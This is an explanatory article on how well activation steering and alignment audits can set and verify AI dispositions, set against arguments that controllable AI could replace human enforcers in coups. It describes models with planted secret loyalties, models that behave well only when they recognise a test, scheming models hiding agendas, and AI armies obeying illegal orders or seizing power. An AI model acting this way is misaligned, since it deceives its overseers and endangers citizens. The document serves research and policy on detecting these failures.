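# How reliably steering and auditing tools can fix an AI model's dispositions

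## What it means to fix a model's dispositions, and the tools used to do it

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece of it. Developers train the model on examples, and its behavior emerges from billions of numerical weights that nobody set by hand. Steering and auditing give developers some ability to change and check that behavior. Steering changes it by altering the model's internal computations while it runs, without retraining. Auditing looks for behaviors that the model hides or that its developers never intended. Both draw on interpretability, the research that explains a model's behavior from its internal workings. The reliability of these tools matters for any product built on a language model, and it would matter far more if AI replaced people in coercive roles, which are jobs such as surveillance, policing or combat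 that enforce someone's will on others.

### Dispositions

A disposition is a stable tendency of a model to act in a certain way across a range of situations. The term comes from philosophy, where the standard example is a fragile glass. A glass that never breaks is still fragile if it would break when struck. In *Finkish Dispositions*, David Lewis (1997) rejected the traditional analysis, which holds that a thing has a disposition to give response r to stimulus s if and only if it would give r when exposed to s.

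Some philosophers still defend that analysis, but the counterexamples to it apply fairly well to language models. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes a glass whose protective packing masks its fragility. The glass is still fragile, but it would survive a blow. A filter that deletes a model's harmful answers before users see them masks a harmful tendency in the same way. The entry also describes a styrofoam dish that mimics fragility. It would break if struck, but only because a nearby person hates the sound and would tear it apart. Similarly, a model with no cautious tendency of its own can give cautious answers because it has been instructed to. Another counterexample is the "fink", a device that makes a dead wire live when someone touches it. Software that switches steering on only when a dangerous request arrives would work the same way. In these cases,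 an observer who saw only the outputs would credit the model alone with behavior that depends on both the model and its surroundings.

Researchers who measure AI behavior have reached a similar position. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) treats a disposition as latent, meaning that evaluators can't observe it directly and have to infer it from patterns across many prompts and contexts. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) use the word "propensity" for much the same thing and distinguish it from capability. More capability helps with a task or at least does no harm, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, an even chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. The second option has the highest expected value, at $15 compared with $10 and $5, so a model that is too timid or too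 reckless chooses badly. The researchers also object to summarizing a propensity as one overall rate, because the rate depends on which situations the test includes. A model that refuses 90% of the harmful requests in one collection might refuse only half of those in another.

Instructions also compete with a model's existing tendencies. *EigenBench* (2025) compared five models under five assigned personas and reported that the persona explained 79% of the variance in scores and the underlying model 21%.

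### Setting, holding and verifying

"Fixing" a disposition covers three jobs. Setting it means getting the model to show the behavior at all. Making it hold means getting the behavior to continue in situations nobody tried, such as another language, a much longer conversation, or a task with higher stakes. Verifying it means having good evidence that it will hold before anyone relies on it. A developer might set a disposition in an afternoon and have very little idea whether it will hold. A disposition may also hold without anyone being able to show that it does.

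*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) proposes a test for telling a stable disposition from a temporary push. The experimenter disturbs the model for a sustained period, then stops. If the original behavior returns in contexts that don't repeat the original prompt or reward cue, that is evidence of a real disposition. The test needs as a control a second system that behaves identically during the evaluation but acquired that behavior another way, such as through prompting instead of training. Even a clean recovery shows only stability, since a bad disposition can be as stable as a good one.

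Another approach is to change the model's environment and observe how its behavior changes. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) varied 12 environmental features for 23 models and measured how each feature affected unsanctioned behavior. Six of the features were strategic, meaning they would matter to a system pursuing its own goal, and six were not.

Verification is difficult because a model can recognize that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. This is called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, passing tests may show only that it is disposed to behave well when tested.

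### Activations and the residual stream

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers, or vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, a model from 2020, had 96). Activations are the numbers the model computes along the way. They vary with the text, unlike the model's weights, which stay the same once training ends.

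Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the layers as sharing a single channel, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds its result back in:

x_next = x + (the layer's output)

At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the token's original vector and everything earlier layers have added. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Whatever a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it.

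This additive design makes steering possible without changing the model's weights. If a researcher adds a vector to the stream at a middle layer, the later layers process it along with everything the model itself has added.

### The steering formula

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, introduced the simple version of the method, which they called activation addition. Other researchers had already searched for useful vectors by optimization, a slow procedure that they had to repeat for each new vector. Turner and colleagues replaced the search with a subtraction. They ran a model on the word "Love", ran it again on "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer both times, and took the difference. When they added that difference while the model was completing the phrase "I hate you because", the continuation turned affectionate.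 In symbols:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the activation at the chosen layer, v is the steering vector, h' is the altered activation, and the number α sets the steering strength. A negative α steers the model away from the behavior. The user must choose α and the layer, and the middle layers generally worked best.

A single pair of prompts gives a noisy vector, because "Love" and "Hate" differ in more than sentiment. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, a paper that others often cite under the name Rimsky, averaged over hundreds of pairs instead. Each pair consists of one multiple-choice question written out twice. One copy ends with the answer letter that matches the behavior and the other with the letter that opposes it. The researchers record the activation at the answer letter in each copy and compute

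v = (1/N) × Σ (a⁺ − a⁻)

where N is the number of pairs, a⁺ is the activation for the matching answer and a⁻ the activation for the opposing one. The two copies share their whole text except the letter, so the subtraction removes most of what has to do with topic and wording, and the averaging reduces what remains. During use, the researchers add the vector at every token position after the user's prompt.

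A toy case shows the arithmetic. Suppose a model's activations had only two numbers, and that the first rose with flattery and the second with the length of the answer. (Real coordinates carry no such convenient labels.) Three contrasting pairs might give:

| Pair | Flattering answer | Frank answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (4, 3) | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |
| 2 | (5, 1) | (2, 2) | (3, −1) |
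| 3 | (3, 4.5) | (2, 3) | (1, 1.5) |
| Mean | | | (2, 0.5) |

The steering vector is v = (2, 0.5). On a new question, the model's activation is h = (3, 4). To reduce flattery, the developer sets α = −1, which gives (3, 4) − (2, 0.5) = (1, 3.5). Flattery drops from 3 to 1, but length also drops, from 4 to 3.5, because the flattering answers in the examples happened to be slightly longer and averaging did not remove that difference. Doubling the strength to α = −2 gives (−1, 3), which doubles both the intended drop in flattery and the unintended drop in length.

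*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that the formula applies the same push regardless of how much of the behavior is already present. In the toy case, an answer that started at (0.5, 4), with hardly any flattery, would land at (−1.5, 3.5). This could be harmless or could make the model gratuitously rude, depending on what the later layers do with such a value.

The effect of α = 1 also depends on the model and layer, since activations are larger in some than in others. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) therefore reports the length of the added vector as a fraction of the typical activation length. In the toy case, v has length 2.06 and h has length 5, so if h is typical, α = 1 adds a vector about 41% as long as a typical activation.

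The papers that introduced these methods tested them fairly lightly. Panickssery and colleagues steered two of Meta's Llama 2 models on seven behaviors and tested each behavior with 50 held-out multiple-choice questions. Later researchers have run much more demanding tests. Raj fixed every setting in advance and then evaluated steering on fresh data across four models. Ong, Sim and colleagues scored 67 behaviors every time they steered one (*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, 2026).

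### Other ways to read or change a model

Sparse autoencoders are small additional networks that researchers train on a model's activations. An autoencoder learns to rewrite each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, called features, many of which correspond to something a person can name. This by itself only reads the model, but researchers can also steer the model by turning a feature up or down. How well this steering works is disputed. The method did worse than simple baselines on an earlier benchmark, AxBench, and Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) defend it against that result in *Steering LLMs?*.

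An even simpler tool, the linear probe, computes a weighted sum of a model's activations and compares it with a threshold. In the toy case, a probe for flattery could take the first number and flag any value above 2, so it would flag (3, 4) and pass (1, 3.5). Probes read activations without changing them. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain information about a behavior, but not whether the model uses that information. Turner and colleagues argue that steering gives stronger evidence of use, because adding the direction changes what the model writes.

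Prompting changes a model's input without modifying anything inside the model. Developers usually do it with a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions before the user's message. Prompting takes little effort and is flexible, but an instruction is either present or absent, whereas the strength of steering can be adjusted. Panickssery and colleagues used the two together and found that steering could usually change behavior more than a system prompt alone.

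Fine-tuning changes a model's weights through further training on selected examples. The change stays in the model, so no one has to add a vector each time it runs. LoRA, a common and more efficient form, freezes the original weights and trains a small set of extra ones. Fine-tuning can teach a model a new skill, which Turner and colleagues doubt that steering can do. It also takes more computation. On one 7-billion-parameter model, Panickssery and colleagues needed ten minutes on two graphics processors to fine-tune a behavior, and less than five minutes on one to compute a steering vector.

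### How an alignment audit works

An alignment audit is an investigation of a model for hidden or unintended dispositions. The auditor typically starts without knowing what is wrong, or whether anything is. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) automates the audit using a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the auditor. It begins with ordinary conversation, in which it sets system prompts, asks questions and follows up on odd answers. The researchers then give it one additional tool at a time. After the auditor has written 25,000 tokens, they ask it for ten guesses about the hidden behavior, and another model judges whether any guess is right. They repeat this 16 times for every combination of audited model and tool.

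The methods an auditor can use depend on their access to the system. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, define black-box access as the ability to choose inputs and see outputs. White-box access means full access to the system, including its weights and activations, and the ability to fine-tune it. "Outside-the-box" access covers training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. They compare a black-box audit to judging software without reading or modifying its source code. There are far too many possible inputs to try, so a black-box audit can easily miss a behavior with a rare trigger.

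Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs, but auditors can do more with them than ask questions. One such tool in AuditBench, prefilling, writes the first words of the model's reply and lets the model continue. Another has the model write the user's next message, in case it discloses more in that role. White-box tools read or change the model's internals. They include sparse autoencoders, and steering vectors that push the model toward honesty, so steering is used for auditing as well as control. An auditor with white-box access can do everything a black-box auditor can, and more, but whether the extra access leads to more findings depends on how the auditor uses it.

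When an audit of a commercial model finds no flaws, the model may have none or the auditor may have missed some, and nobody can tell which. Researchers therefore test auditing methods on model organisms, which are models they have deliberately given a known flaw. *Model Organisms of Misalignment*, a 2023 essay by a team at Anthropic, argued for using them to learn what causes such failures and to check which techniques catch them.

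AuditBench contains 56 such models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors. These range from mild ones, like flattery, to more alarming ones, like a secret loyalty, which is a concealed disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group. (Singular loyalty, by contrast, is an AI system's open obedience to one person or small group above law and institutions.) The first versions of the models often disclosed their behavior when asked, which made the test too easy, so the researchers trained them further until they did so much less often.

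Planted flaws are artificial, and a commenter on the 2023 essay doubted that model organisms, at least early ones, are much help in predicting what will happen in practice. The essay acknowledges a tension between showing that a failure is possible and studying how it arises naturally. A flaw that arose by accident might be easier or much harder to find than a planted one.

### What to measure

The obvious way to evaluate a steering method is to measure the size of its intended effect. Raj measures it as the change in the average probability a model gives to the answer matching the behavior. For free-form writing, Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate each answer from 1 to 10.

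That figure means little without measures of side effects and capability loss. A side effect is a change that steering causes in a behavior it was not aimed at, like the shorter answers in the toy case. Capability loss is the fall in a model's performance on ordinary tasks. Raj sets a limit on capability loss of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on three standard benchmarks and accepts a steering strength only if the pessimistic end of the 95% confidence interval stays within the limit on all three.

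Persistence in new situations is harder to define, because "new" can mean a fresh question of the same type or a different kind of task. Raj's minimum standard is to freeze the layer and the strength, then evaluate them on data not used to choose them, without readjusting them afterward. A setting passes only if the behavioral gain persists and the capability limit is still met.

The natural measure for audits is the detection rate, the share of planted behaviors that the auditor finds. It has to be read alongside the false-alarm rate, the share of sound models in which the auditor reports a flaw. AuditBench counts a success if any one of ten guesses is right, so an auditor can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Outside the laboratory, wrong guesses would be a serious problem. Suppose 10 models in 1,000 had a secret loyalty, and an audit flagged 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It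 would flag 9 models with a secret loyalty and 99 without one, so eleven out of every twelve flags would be false.

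## The view that controllable AI could replace human enforcers

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that loyal AI, including AI with secret loyalties, could let one person or a very small group seize a country and keep control of it. Forethought is a research organization that studies the transition to very advanced AI. The paper is meant as a warning, and much of it is about prevention. The warning only makes sense if AI could take over the work of soldiers, police and officials and obey more dependably than they do, so the paper is also a good source for the arguments that it could.

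### The argument

In outline, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Rulers depend on the cooperation of many people. (This is a claim about politics and involves no AI.)
2. AI could do those people's work. (This needs much more capable AI and robots, but no interpretability.)
3. Whoever controls the AI can set its loyalty. (Developers could attempt this with ordinary training.)
4. They can also check that the loyalty is real and will last. (Interpretability would help here, because good behavior in tests may not be enough.)
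5. So the restraint that comes from needing people's cooperation disappears.

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy running. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually gave way to a more democratic one because so much of society was unhappy with its rule. Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders, as some have at important moments.

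The premise that AI could replace human enforcers is a forecast. Forethought is describing AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and public administration, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers completely. In April 2025 it wrote that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI might plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. AI wouldn't have to replace all of the enforcers. Some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions because the rest of the army didn't intervene.

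Making an AI enforcer loyal to a leader might be relatively easy, because developers already write a model spec, a document describing how a model should behave, and train the model to follow it. A leader might need little more than that. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival, and the head of state insists that they obey the commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which comes first, so the robots carry out illegal orders in some situations. Forethought adds that the military AI of 2025 followed instructions and left questions of legality to human operators, so an obedient robot army would continue existing practice.

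Forethought doesn't present the claim about checking as a premise, and its argument may depend on that claim less than it first appears. A leader who knew that an AI army was unreliable would be foolish to use it. But a leader who wrongly believed it was loyal could still stage a coup, which might succeed until the AI seized power for itself. The leader therefore only needs to trust the AI to stage a coup, though staying in power afterward requires the AI to actually be loyal.

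Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, suggested that a company head who was 95% sure of an AI's loyalty should still hold back, since a 5% chance of helping AI take over is a terrible gamble for someone with a comfortable life. Davidson replied that companies might release such a system anyway, at a risk of 5% or 0.5%, and that training it to be loyal to them wouldn't obviously add much to the danger. He conceded that anyone planning a coup would probably have to deploy the system faster and more widely than they otherwise would, and that real worry about misalignment would make them hesitate. So whether AI replaces human enforcers depends partly on how reckless leaders are, and a reckless leader might rely on AI even if the tools fall well short of guaranteeing its loyalty.

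### Singular and secret loyalty

A singular loyalty is open, so the obstacles to it are mostly political. A president can argue in public that military AI ought to obey the commander-in-chief. Davidson thinks such loyalty might be legal under current US law but would violate the intention behind the Constitution. Forethought doesn't expect AI to be slavishly loyal by default, because people will press for systems that respect laws and ethical norms. But it worries that leaders have the motive and authority to push back, and that a war or other emergency would reduce scrutiny.

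An AI with a secret loyalty would, like a spy, serve one party while appearing to serve another. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company, particularly if AI has replaced the employees who might have noticed and objected. A loyalty planted in the company's research systems could pass to the models those systems help build, including some that the military later uses.

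This route is technically much harder. Davidson told AXRP that a company would have to worry about tests its own employees might run, records of the training data, and detection methods that might be invented years later. A modern military would also use hundreds of specialized AI systems, and it may be very difficult to make them all answer to the same person. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, he said that undetected secret loyalties were not yet a risk because models weren't clever enough to maintain them. Someone who could try a million inputs would probably notice that something was wrong.

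He nevertheless expects secret loyalties to become feasible before scheming does, because people could put a large, deliberate effort into creating one. A scheming model acquires its hidden agenda during training without anyone intending it, and has to work out for itself how to avoid detection.

Better interpretability could reassure a ruler that an openly loyal army really was loyal, which would make singular loyalty more attractive. But it would also make a secret loyalty harder to hide if independent auditors used it.

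### The alignment trap and the case for obedience

The alignment trap, an argument from October 2024, extends this worry to safety research in general. Making AI safer often means making it easier to control, which helps whoever controls it. Stalin could never be certain of his subordinates, and the East German secret police relied on informants who made mistakes or changed sides. AI that served its operators perfectly would remove such weaknesses from a repressive state. Such AI would also be easier to sell, which would speed up AI development. The argument therefore favors slowing development over making AI more controllable, and raises the possibility of keeping some alignment research private.

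Critics replied that AI nobody can control might take power for itself, which would be little better. They also pointed out that safety research varies in how much it would help a would-be dictator. Showing that AI is dangerous does little for one, but a reliable way to make AI obey could help a great deal. Steering would provide this if it worked well enough. Auditing could help or hinder a would-be dictator, depending on who did it.

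Other people think obedience is a good goal for AI. They see intelligence and obedience as separate qualities, so they think a system could be far more capable than any person and still do only what people told it to. It would follow the intent of its instructions as well as the wording and report honestly on its actions, but it wouldn't need to love humanity. People could use such systems as extremely powerful tools, for example to look for a cure for cancer.

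This view assumes that the technical problem is solvable, in the sense that models can be made steadily more obedient, though never with a 100% guarantee. Cryptography offers a hopeful comparison, because each small increase in the length of a key makes an attacker's task exponentially harder, so a little extra computation adds a lot of security. Nobody knows whether extra computing power would improve obedience at anything like that rate. A model that can follow instructions also may not do so reliably. Training on supervised examples supports conclusions about a model's average behavior, but an armed robot could do enormous harm in a rare case that nobody had supervised.

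The case for obedience includes a warning that governments are unlikely to choose an AI that would leak evidence of illegal spying or refuse to launch a nuclear weapon, even though people who did such things have sometimes protected everyone else. The suggested remedies are to keep people involved in high-stakes decisions and to require government AI to put the constitution and other laws first.

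Developers do want obedience of some kind. In September 2026, Microsoft AI published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* that would forbid the company's in-house models to resist shutdown or hide their reasoning (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown*). Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, described the code as a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*). The 37-page draft is meant to keep people in meaningful control of the development of superintelligence and to guide work on models in 2027 and beyond (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*).

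All this is evidence of what Microsoft wants, but not much evidence that Microsoft can get it. A model that accepts shutdown also wouldn't necessarily serve one leader, because it could still refuse an illegal order.

### What these authors expect

None of them claims that present tools are good enough. Forethought wrote in 2025 that every risk it described depended on AI much more advanced than the systems of the time. It added that existing guardrails would be too easy to get around and that making models robust against determined misuse was still fundamentally difficult. Davidson told AXRP that the models of the day were not very reliable and had somewhat haphazard personalities. The case for obedience calls for several nines of reliability (say, 99.9% or better) before AI is used where failures would be serious. The greatest danger it identifies is partial success, in which a model seems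 safe enough to deploy and then fails in situations nobody foresaw.

On AXRP, Davidson put the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10%, a number he called "very made up". His figure for AI takeover was about the same. He explained the 10% by imagining two uncertain steps, each with a probability of 40%, though these multiply to 16%. He then wondered whether the figure should be higher, since either a company or a president could attempt a coup. The estimate covers every kind of AI-enabled coup, including some that wouldn't need robot soldiers, so it isn't the probability that developers will learn to guarantee obedience. Neither the alignment trap nor the case for obedience has its own probability estimate.

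### Using the same tools to expose a loyalty

One reply to the argument is that anything that helps a leader verify loyalty can also help an auditor discover it. Forethought largely agrees. It recommends that independent organizations audit models for alignment, with access to each model's internals, its training data and, ideally, the training code and its change history. Developers could also record a digital fingerprint of a finished model so that others could later check whether anyone had altered it. If there were two or more strong developers, they could audit each other's systems.

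Its answer is that auditors may still miss a secret loyalty. They might have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or too little access. If one company were far ahead, it might be the only one with the expertise to examine its models, and the AI it used for the job might share the secret loyalty. An audit at the time of a military purchase could also come too late if the company's internal systems were already compromised. Davidson adds that researchers have mostly studied flaws that arose by accident or that they planted as demonstrations. He wants many more tests in which one team tries to hide a loyalty from another. Researchers have begun to measure how often auditors find planted loyalties.

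Audits also do little about singular loyalty. If a government openly orders robots that obey the president, an auditor has nothing to uncover. People would have to stop the order through courts, legislatures and contracts.

### Making AI loyal to the law

Another reply is that developers could make AI loyal to the law instead of a leader, which Forethought also recommends. It says AI systems should refuse illegal orders and requests to help plant secret loyalties, and that control over military AI should be divided among enough people that no one person could use it for a coup. More tentatively, it suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens.

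Technically, though, obedience to the law is a disposition like any other, which developers would have to set, make durable and verify. Tools too weak to guarantee that an AI army stays loyal to a leader couldn't guarantee that it obeys the law either. Forethought seems aware of this, because it also recommends an emergency off-switch for autonomous weapons that doesn't depend on a neural network generalizing correctly.

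The law can also be unclear, especially in a constitutional crisis, when different authorities claim to be in the right. Forethought considers several ways for AI to interpret the law and finds a problem with each. If AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote the rules, the writer gains enormous power. If it defers to a court or committee, the judges could use the AI to take over. If it relies on its own reading, it might act on a loophole nobody had noticed. A more promising variant is for AI to predict what the judges would decide if they acted in good faith, although "good faith" is hard to define. Forethought most firmly advises searching for as many difficult cases as possible and testing models on all of them before deployment.

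Filan raised a different objection on AXRP, that perfect obedience to law could make countries too stable. The United States, for example, began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson accepted that even a careful version of law-following might lock in too much. He pointed out that a country with an automated army can't avoid the question, because training will determine what the army does if, say, California illegally declares independence.

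Finally, a powerful leader could remove the safeguards. Forethought admits this, but thinks the safeguards would still help. A government can't rewrite its contract with an AI company without the company's agreement, and other powerful people would have reason to resist. Forethought also suspects that many potential coup leaders are opportunists, who would take an easy chance but wouldn't work to create one.

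## The view that present tools cannot guarantee obedience

Whether developers want an AI enforcer to obey a president or a constitution, they need a way of knowing that it will. Skeptics argue, partly on logical grounds, that present tools can't provide one. A guarantee of obedience has to cover every situation the system might meet, including ones nobody has tried and ones an opponent has arranged, but tests cover only a sample. Passing many tests may be strong evidence about the untested situations, but only if there is reason to think they resemble the tested ones.

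*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) examines this step from tests to real use. In June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which AI agents (models that pursue goals over many steps, using tools and memory) search intelligence systems and give commanders options. The department promised rigorous testing. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices and concluded that they rest on eight assumptions, all of which agents weaken. Testers can still collect sound data about an agent, but the data don't justify conclusions about its behavior in the field.

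Writing about software in general, Shaw (2026) argues in *Correctness, confidence, and context* that because generative AI has a statistical foundation, any assurance about its results can only be a statement of probability. This leaves open how small a probability of failure testing can establish.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a model has the same probability p of disobeying in every test, and that the tests are independent. It passes one test with probability 1 − p and all n tests with probability (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a perfect record, set that probability to 5%:

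(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If the true failure rate were higher than three divided by the number of tests, a perfect record would occur less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and medical researchers use it to put an upper limit on the rate of side effects that never appeared in a trial.

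After 4,100 clean tests, the upper bound on the rate of disobedience is 3/4,100, or about 0.07%. A model that disobeyed at that rate would do so about 730 times in a million decisions. The true number could be zero, but the tests can't rule out 730. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean tests, or about 4.7 million tests if one of them turns up a failure. Even a model that disobeyed once per million decisions on average would have a 63% chance of disobeying at least once in the next million.

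Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, concluded that anyone who wants very high confidence in a program's reliability must already have good grounds for it before testing starts, such as a thorough understanding of the design. Suppose an observer starts with no idea how reliable a program is and watches it run for a time t₀ without failing. On their analysis, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t + t₀). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%, and the chance of another 9,000 is 10%. Also, in data from several large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

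### Where the tests and real use differ

These calculations overstate the strength of the tests. If the 4,100 tests were 41 scenarios, each reworded 100 times, and the model treated every rewording alike, they would count as only 41 independent tests, and the bound would rise to about 7%. The rule also assumes that the graders notice every failure. If they caught only half of a model's failures, 4,100 clean results would give a bound of about 0.15%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study looked for harm before accepting that there was none.

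The tests may also not be a fair sample of real use. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to predict reliability in one environment from tests in a different one. Similarly, an AI guard might obey in every simulated protest but behave differently in a real riot where it received contradictory orders.

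Richard and colleagues observe that an agent with a memory changes from week to week, even if nobody updates it. Each step the agent takes also affects what it sees next, so small variations can build on one another. Changes that seem too minor to test already cause problems in more ordinary software. Shaw cites the July 2024 failure in which a flawed configuration file from the security company CrowdStrike caused outages on 8.5 million Windows machines. CrowdStrike had validated its code in February, but the new file was only data, as a new system prompt or steering vector would be.

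Failures may depend on rare conditions. If one situation in 10,000 contains a combination of details that always makes a model disobey, the 4,100 tests would have about a two-thirds chance of missing it, even if they were a perfect random sample of real use. In peaceful use, that combination would cause around 100 failures in a million decisions, well within the bound. But an opponent who discovered it could make the model fail every time. The rule of three bounds the failure rate for a particular mix of situations, and in policing or combat other people can choose the mix.

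A model may also behave well because it recognizes that it is being tested. Critics made this point in reply to Boaz Barak's *Machines of Faithful Obedience* (Windows on Theory, 2025), the essay behind the case for obedience described earlier. One critic thought Barak understated the danger by worrying mainly about partial success. A very capable model might look obedient enough to pass every check before deployment and still have different long-term aims. It might never disobey during testing and then disobey often once disobedience could succeed, whereas the rule of three assumes that failures are scattered at random through a model's decisions.

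The critic added that finding such behavior in earlier models wouldn't necessarily stop companies from deploying later ones, particularly during an arms race. Barak replied that hidden disobedience could count as a form of the partial success he feared. He also agreed that researchers should aim for models that don't misbehave even in situations contrived to tempt them, since attacks that look academic often become practical later. The two mostly disagreed about whether developers are likely to reach that standard in time, and neither could measure the probability of the critic's scenario.

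### What access to the internals adds

If testing can't provide enough confidence, examining the model's internals might. Casper and colleagues give the main argument for trying. Without further assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black-box system, because queries can reveal failures but can't rule them out. A developer who knows the tests in advance can also correct the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying flaw. With only black-box access, an auditor can't examine a model separately from any filters that mask its tendencies.

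An auditor with white-box access can search for failures more efficiently by calculating how small changes to the input would affect the output, instead of guessing. The auditor can also disturb the activations directly, which may expose a failure even when the text that would trigger it is hard to find. A model that withstands these attacks warrants more confidence than one tested only by asking it questions.

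Casper and colleagues also describe how a model's internals could provide evidence that it lacks a flaw. Suppose an auditor fears that a model flatters users by echoing their politics. If a classifier trained on the model's activations could not tell conservative users from liberal ones, the model would probably lack the information it needs for that kind of flattery. This is better evidence than a long list of conversations without flattery, though the classifier might be too crude to find the information. The method would work less well for obedience. To obey an order, a model has to represent what the order is and who is giving it, so it will usually also have the information it needs to disobey.

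They argue that rigorous audits need more than black-box access, but not that white-box access provides a guarantee. They thought that thoroughly understanding a model's computations might provide strong assurance, but in 2024 researchers had managed this only for simple tasks, and applying it to large models was an open challenge. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) partly defends black-box audits because they show how the system actually behaves. Records of that behavior are useful because an explanation of a model's internals can be mistaken. That is a good reason to require both kinds of access, but this advantage doesn't extend to answers nobody has recorded.

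### Why a labeled direction is a hypothesis

Researchers might try to avoid the sampling problem by steering the model, which would mean finding a direction in its activations that represents obedience and keeping it turned up. But they would compute that direction from examples they chose, so the label "obedience" would be their hypothesis about what the model represents.

If the examples contrast answers that carry out an order with answers that refuse it, the resulting direction might represent obedience to legitimate authority, eagerness to please whoever is speaking, or a reluctance to refuse anything. Adding any of these would make the model carry out more orders in the laboratory, so the experiment would appear to confirm whichever label the researchers had chosen. The difference would become obvious when an impostor gave the order, because a model that was eager to please would obey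 the impostor too. The experiment therefore shows that the direction affects the model's behavior, but not that the researchers have named it correctly or that nothing else in the model could cause it to disobey.

In *STEERCHECK*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) tested how specific such an effect is. They computed a vector meant to reduce flattery in Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, and compared it with 960 other directions of three kinds. To make the comparison fair, they scaled every direction to disturb the model's output on unrelated text by about the same amount.

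None of the 320 completely random directions had as large an average effect as the real vector. Researchers usually make this comparison, and on its own it would suggest that the vector was specific to flattery. Another 320 directions came from the same pairs of examples as the real vector, but with the "flattering" label randomly switched between the two answers in each pair. Four of these had a larger effect than the real vector, so the vector missed the strict standard the researchers had set in advance. This shows that the usual comparison is too easy, but not that the vector's label is wrong, because all four pointed in much the same direction as the real vector.

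On average, steering moved the model in the intended direction, but on at least seven of 128 questions it pushed the model the other way, and a guarantee has to cover those questions too. A vector for switching from English to French did pass the full check in both Qwen and a DeepSeek model. However, French is much easier to recognize than obedience, and even these passes depended on statistical assumptions that needed to hold almost exactly.

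### The comparison with aircraft and medicines

One reply is that nobody proves an airliner or a medicine safe either. Regulators approve both on the basis of evidence, and most people accept that. Shaw defends this attitude for software, where she considers "sufficient correctness" usually a more sensible goal than perfection because preventing every failure can cost more than dealing with the failures. She adds that the required confidence should rise with the degree of automation and the consequences of failure. An AI enforcer would be highly automated and its failures could be very serious, so by this standard it would need far more confidence than most software.

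The comparison with medicines holds quite well statistically. Methoxyflurane is an inhaled painkiller, and *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a safety study of 1,250 planned patients, run after the drug's approval to meet regulators' requirements. By the rule of three, if none of those patients had liver trouble, the true rate could still be as high as 2.4 per 1,000. Regulators had accepted the drug with some uncertainty remaining and required its maker to keep studying it, which could be a reasonable way to approve some uses of AI. But a drug's side effects don't depend on whether anyone is studying the patient, whereas a model that can recognize tests may behave better during them. Adding more tests may then not reduce the uncertainty as it does for a drug.

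Aircraft are a less favorable comparison for AI than they first appear, because engineers don't rely on tests alone to show that an airliner is safe. Civil airliners are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of flight. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that establishing this by tests alone would take more than 100,000 years. Engineers get the rest of their confidence from understanding the design, and Bloomfield and Rushby consider an equivalent understanding of AI infeasible.

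Littlewood and Strigini explain why other kinds of engineering have this advantage. Engineers can build a part to withstand more stress than it will meet in use, then reasonably expect it to survive. They can also change a trusted design a little at a time. Software has no comparable measure of stress, and it fails because of particular combinations of events that may not look extreme. A language model that obeys a shocking order could refuse a mild one because of an odd phrase.

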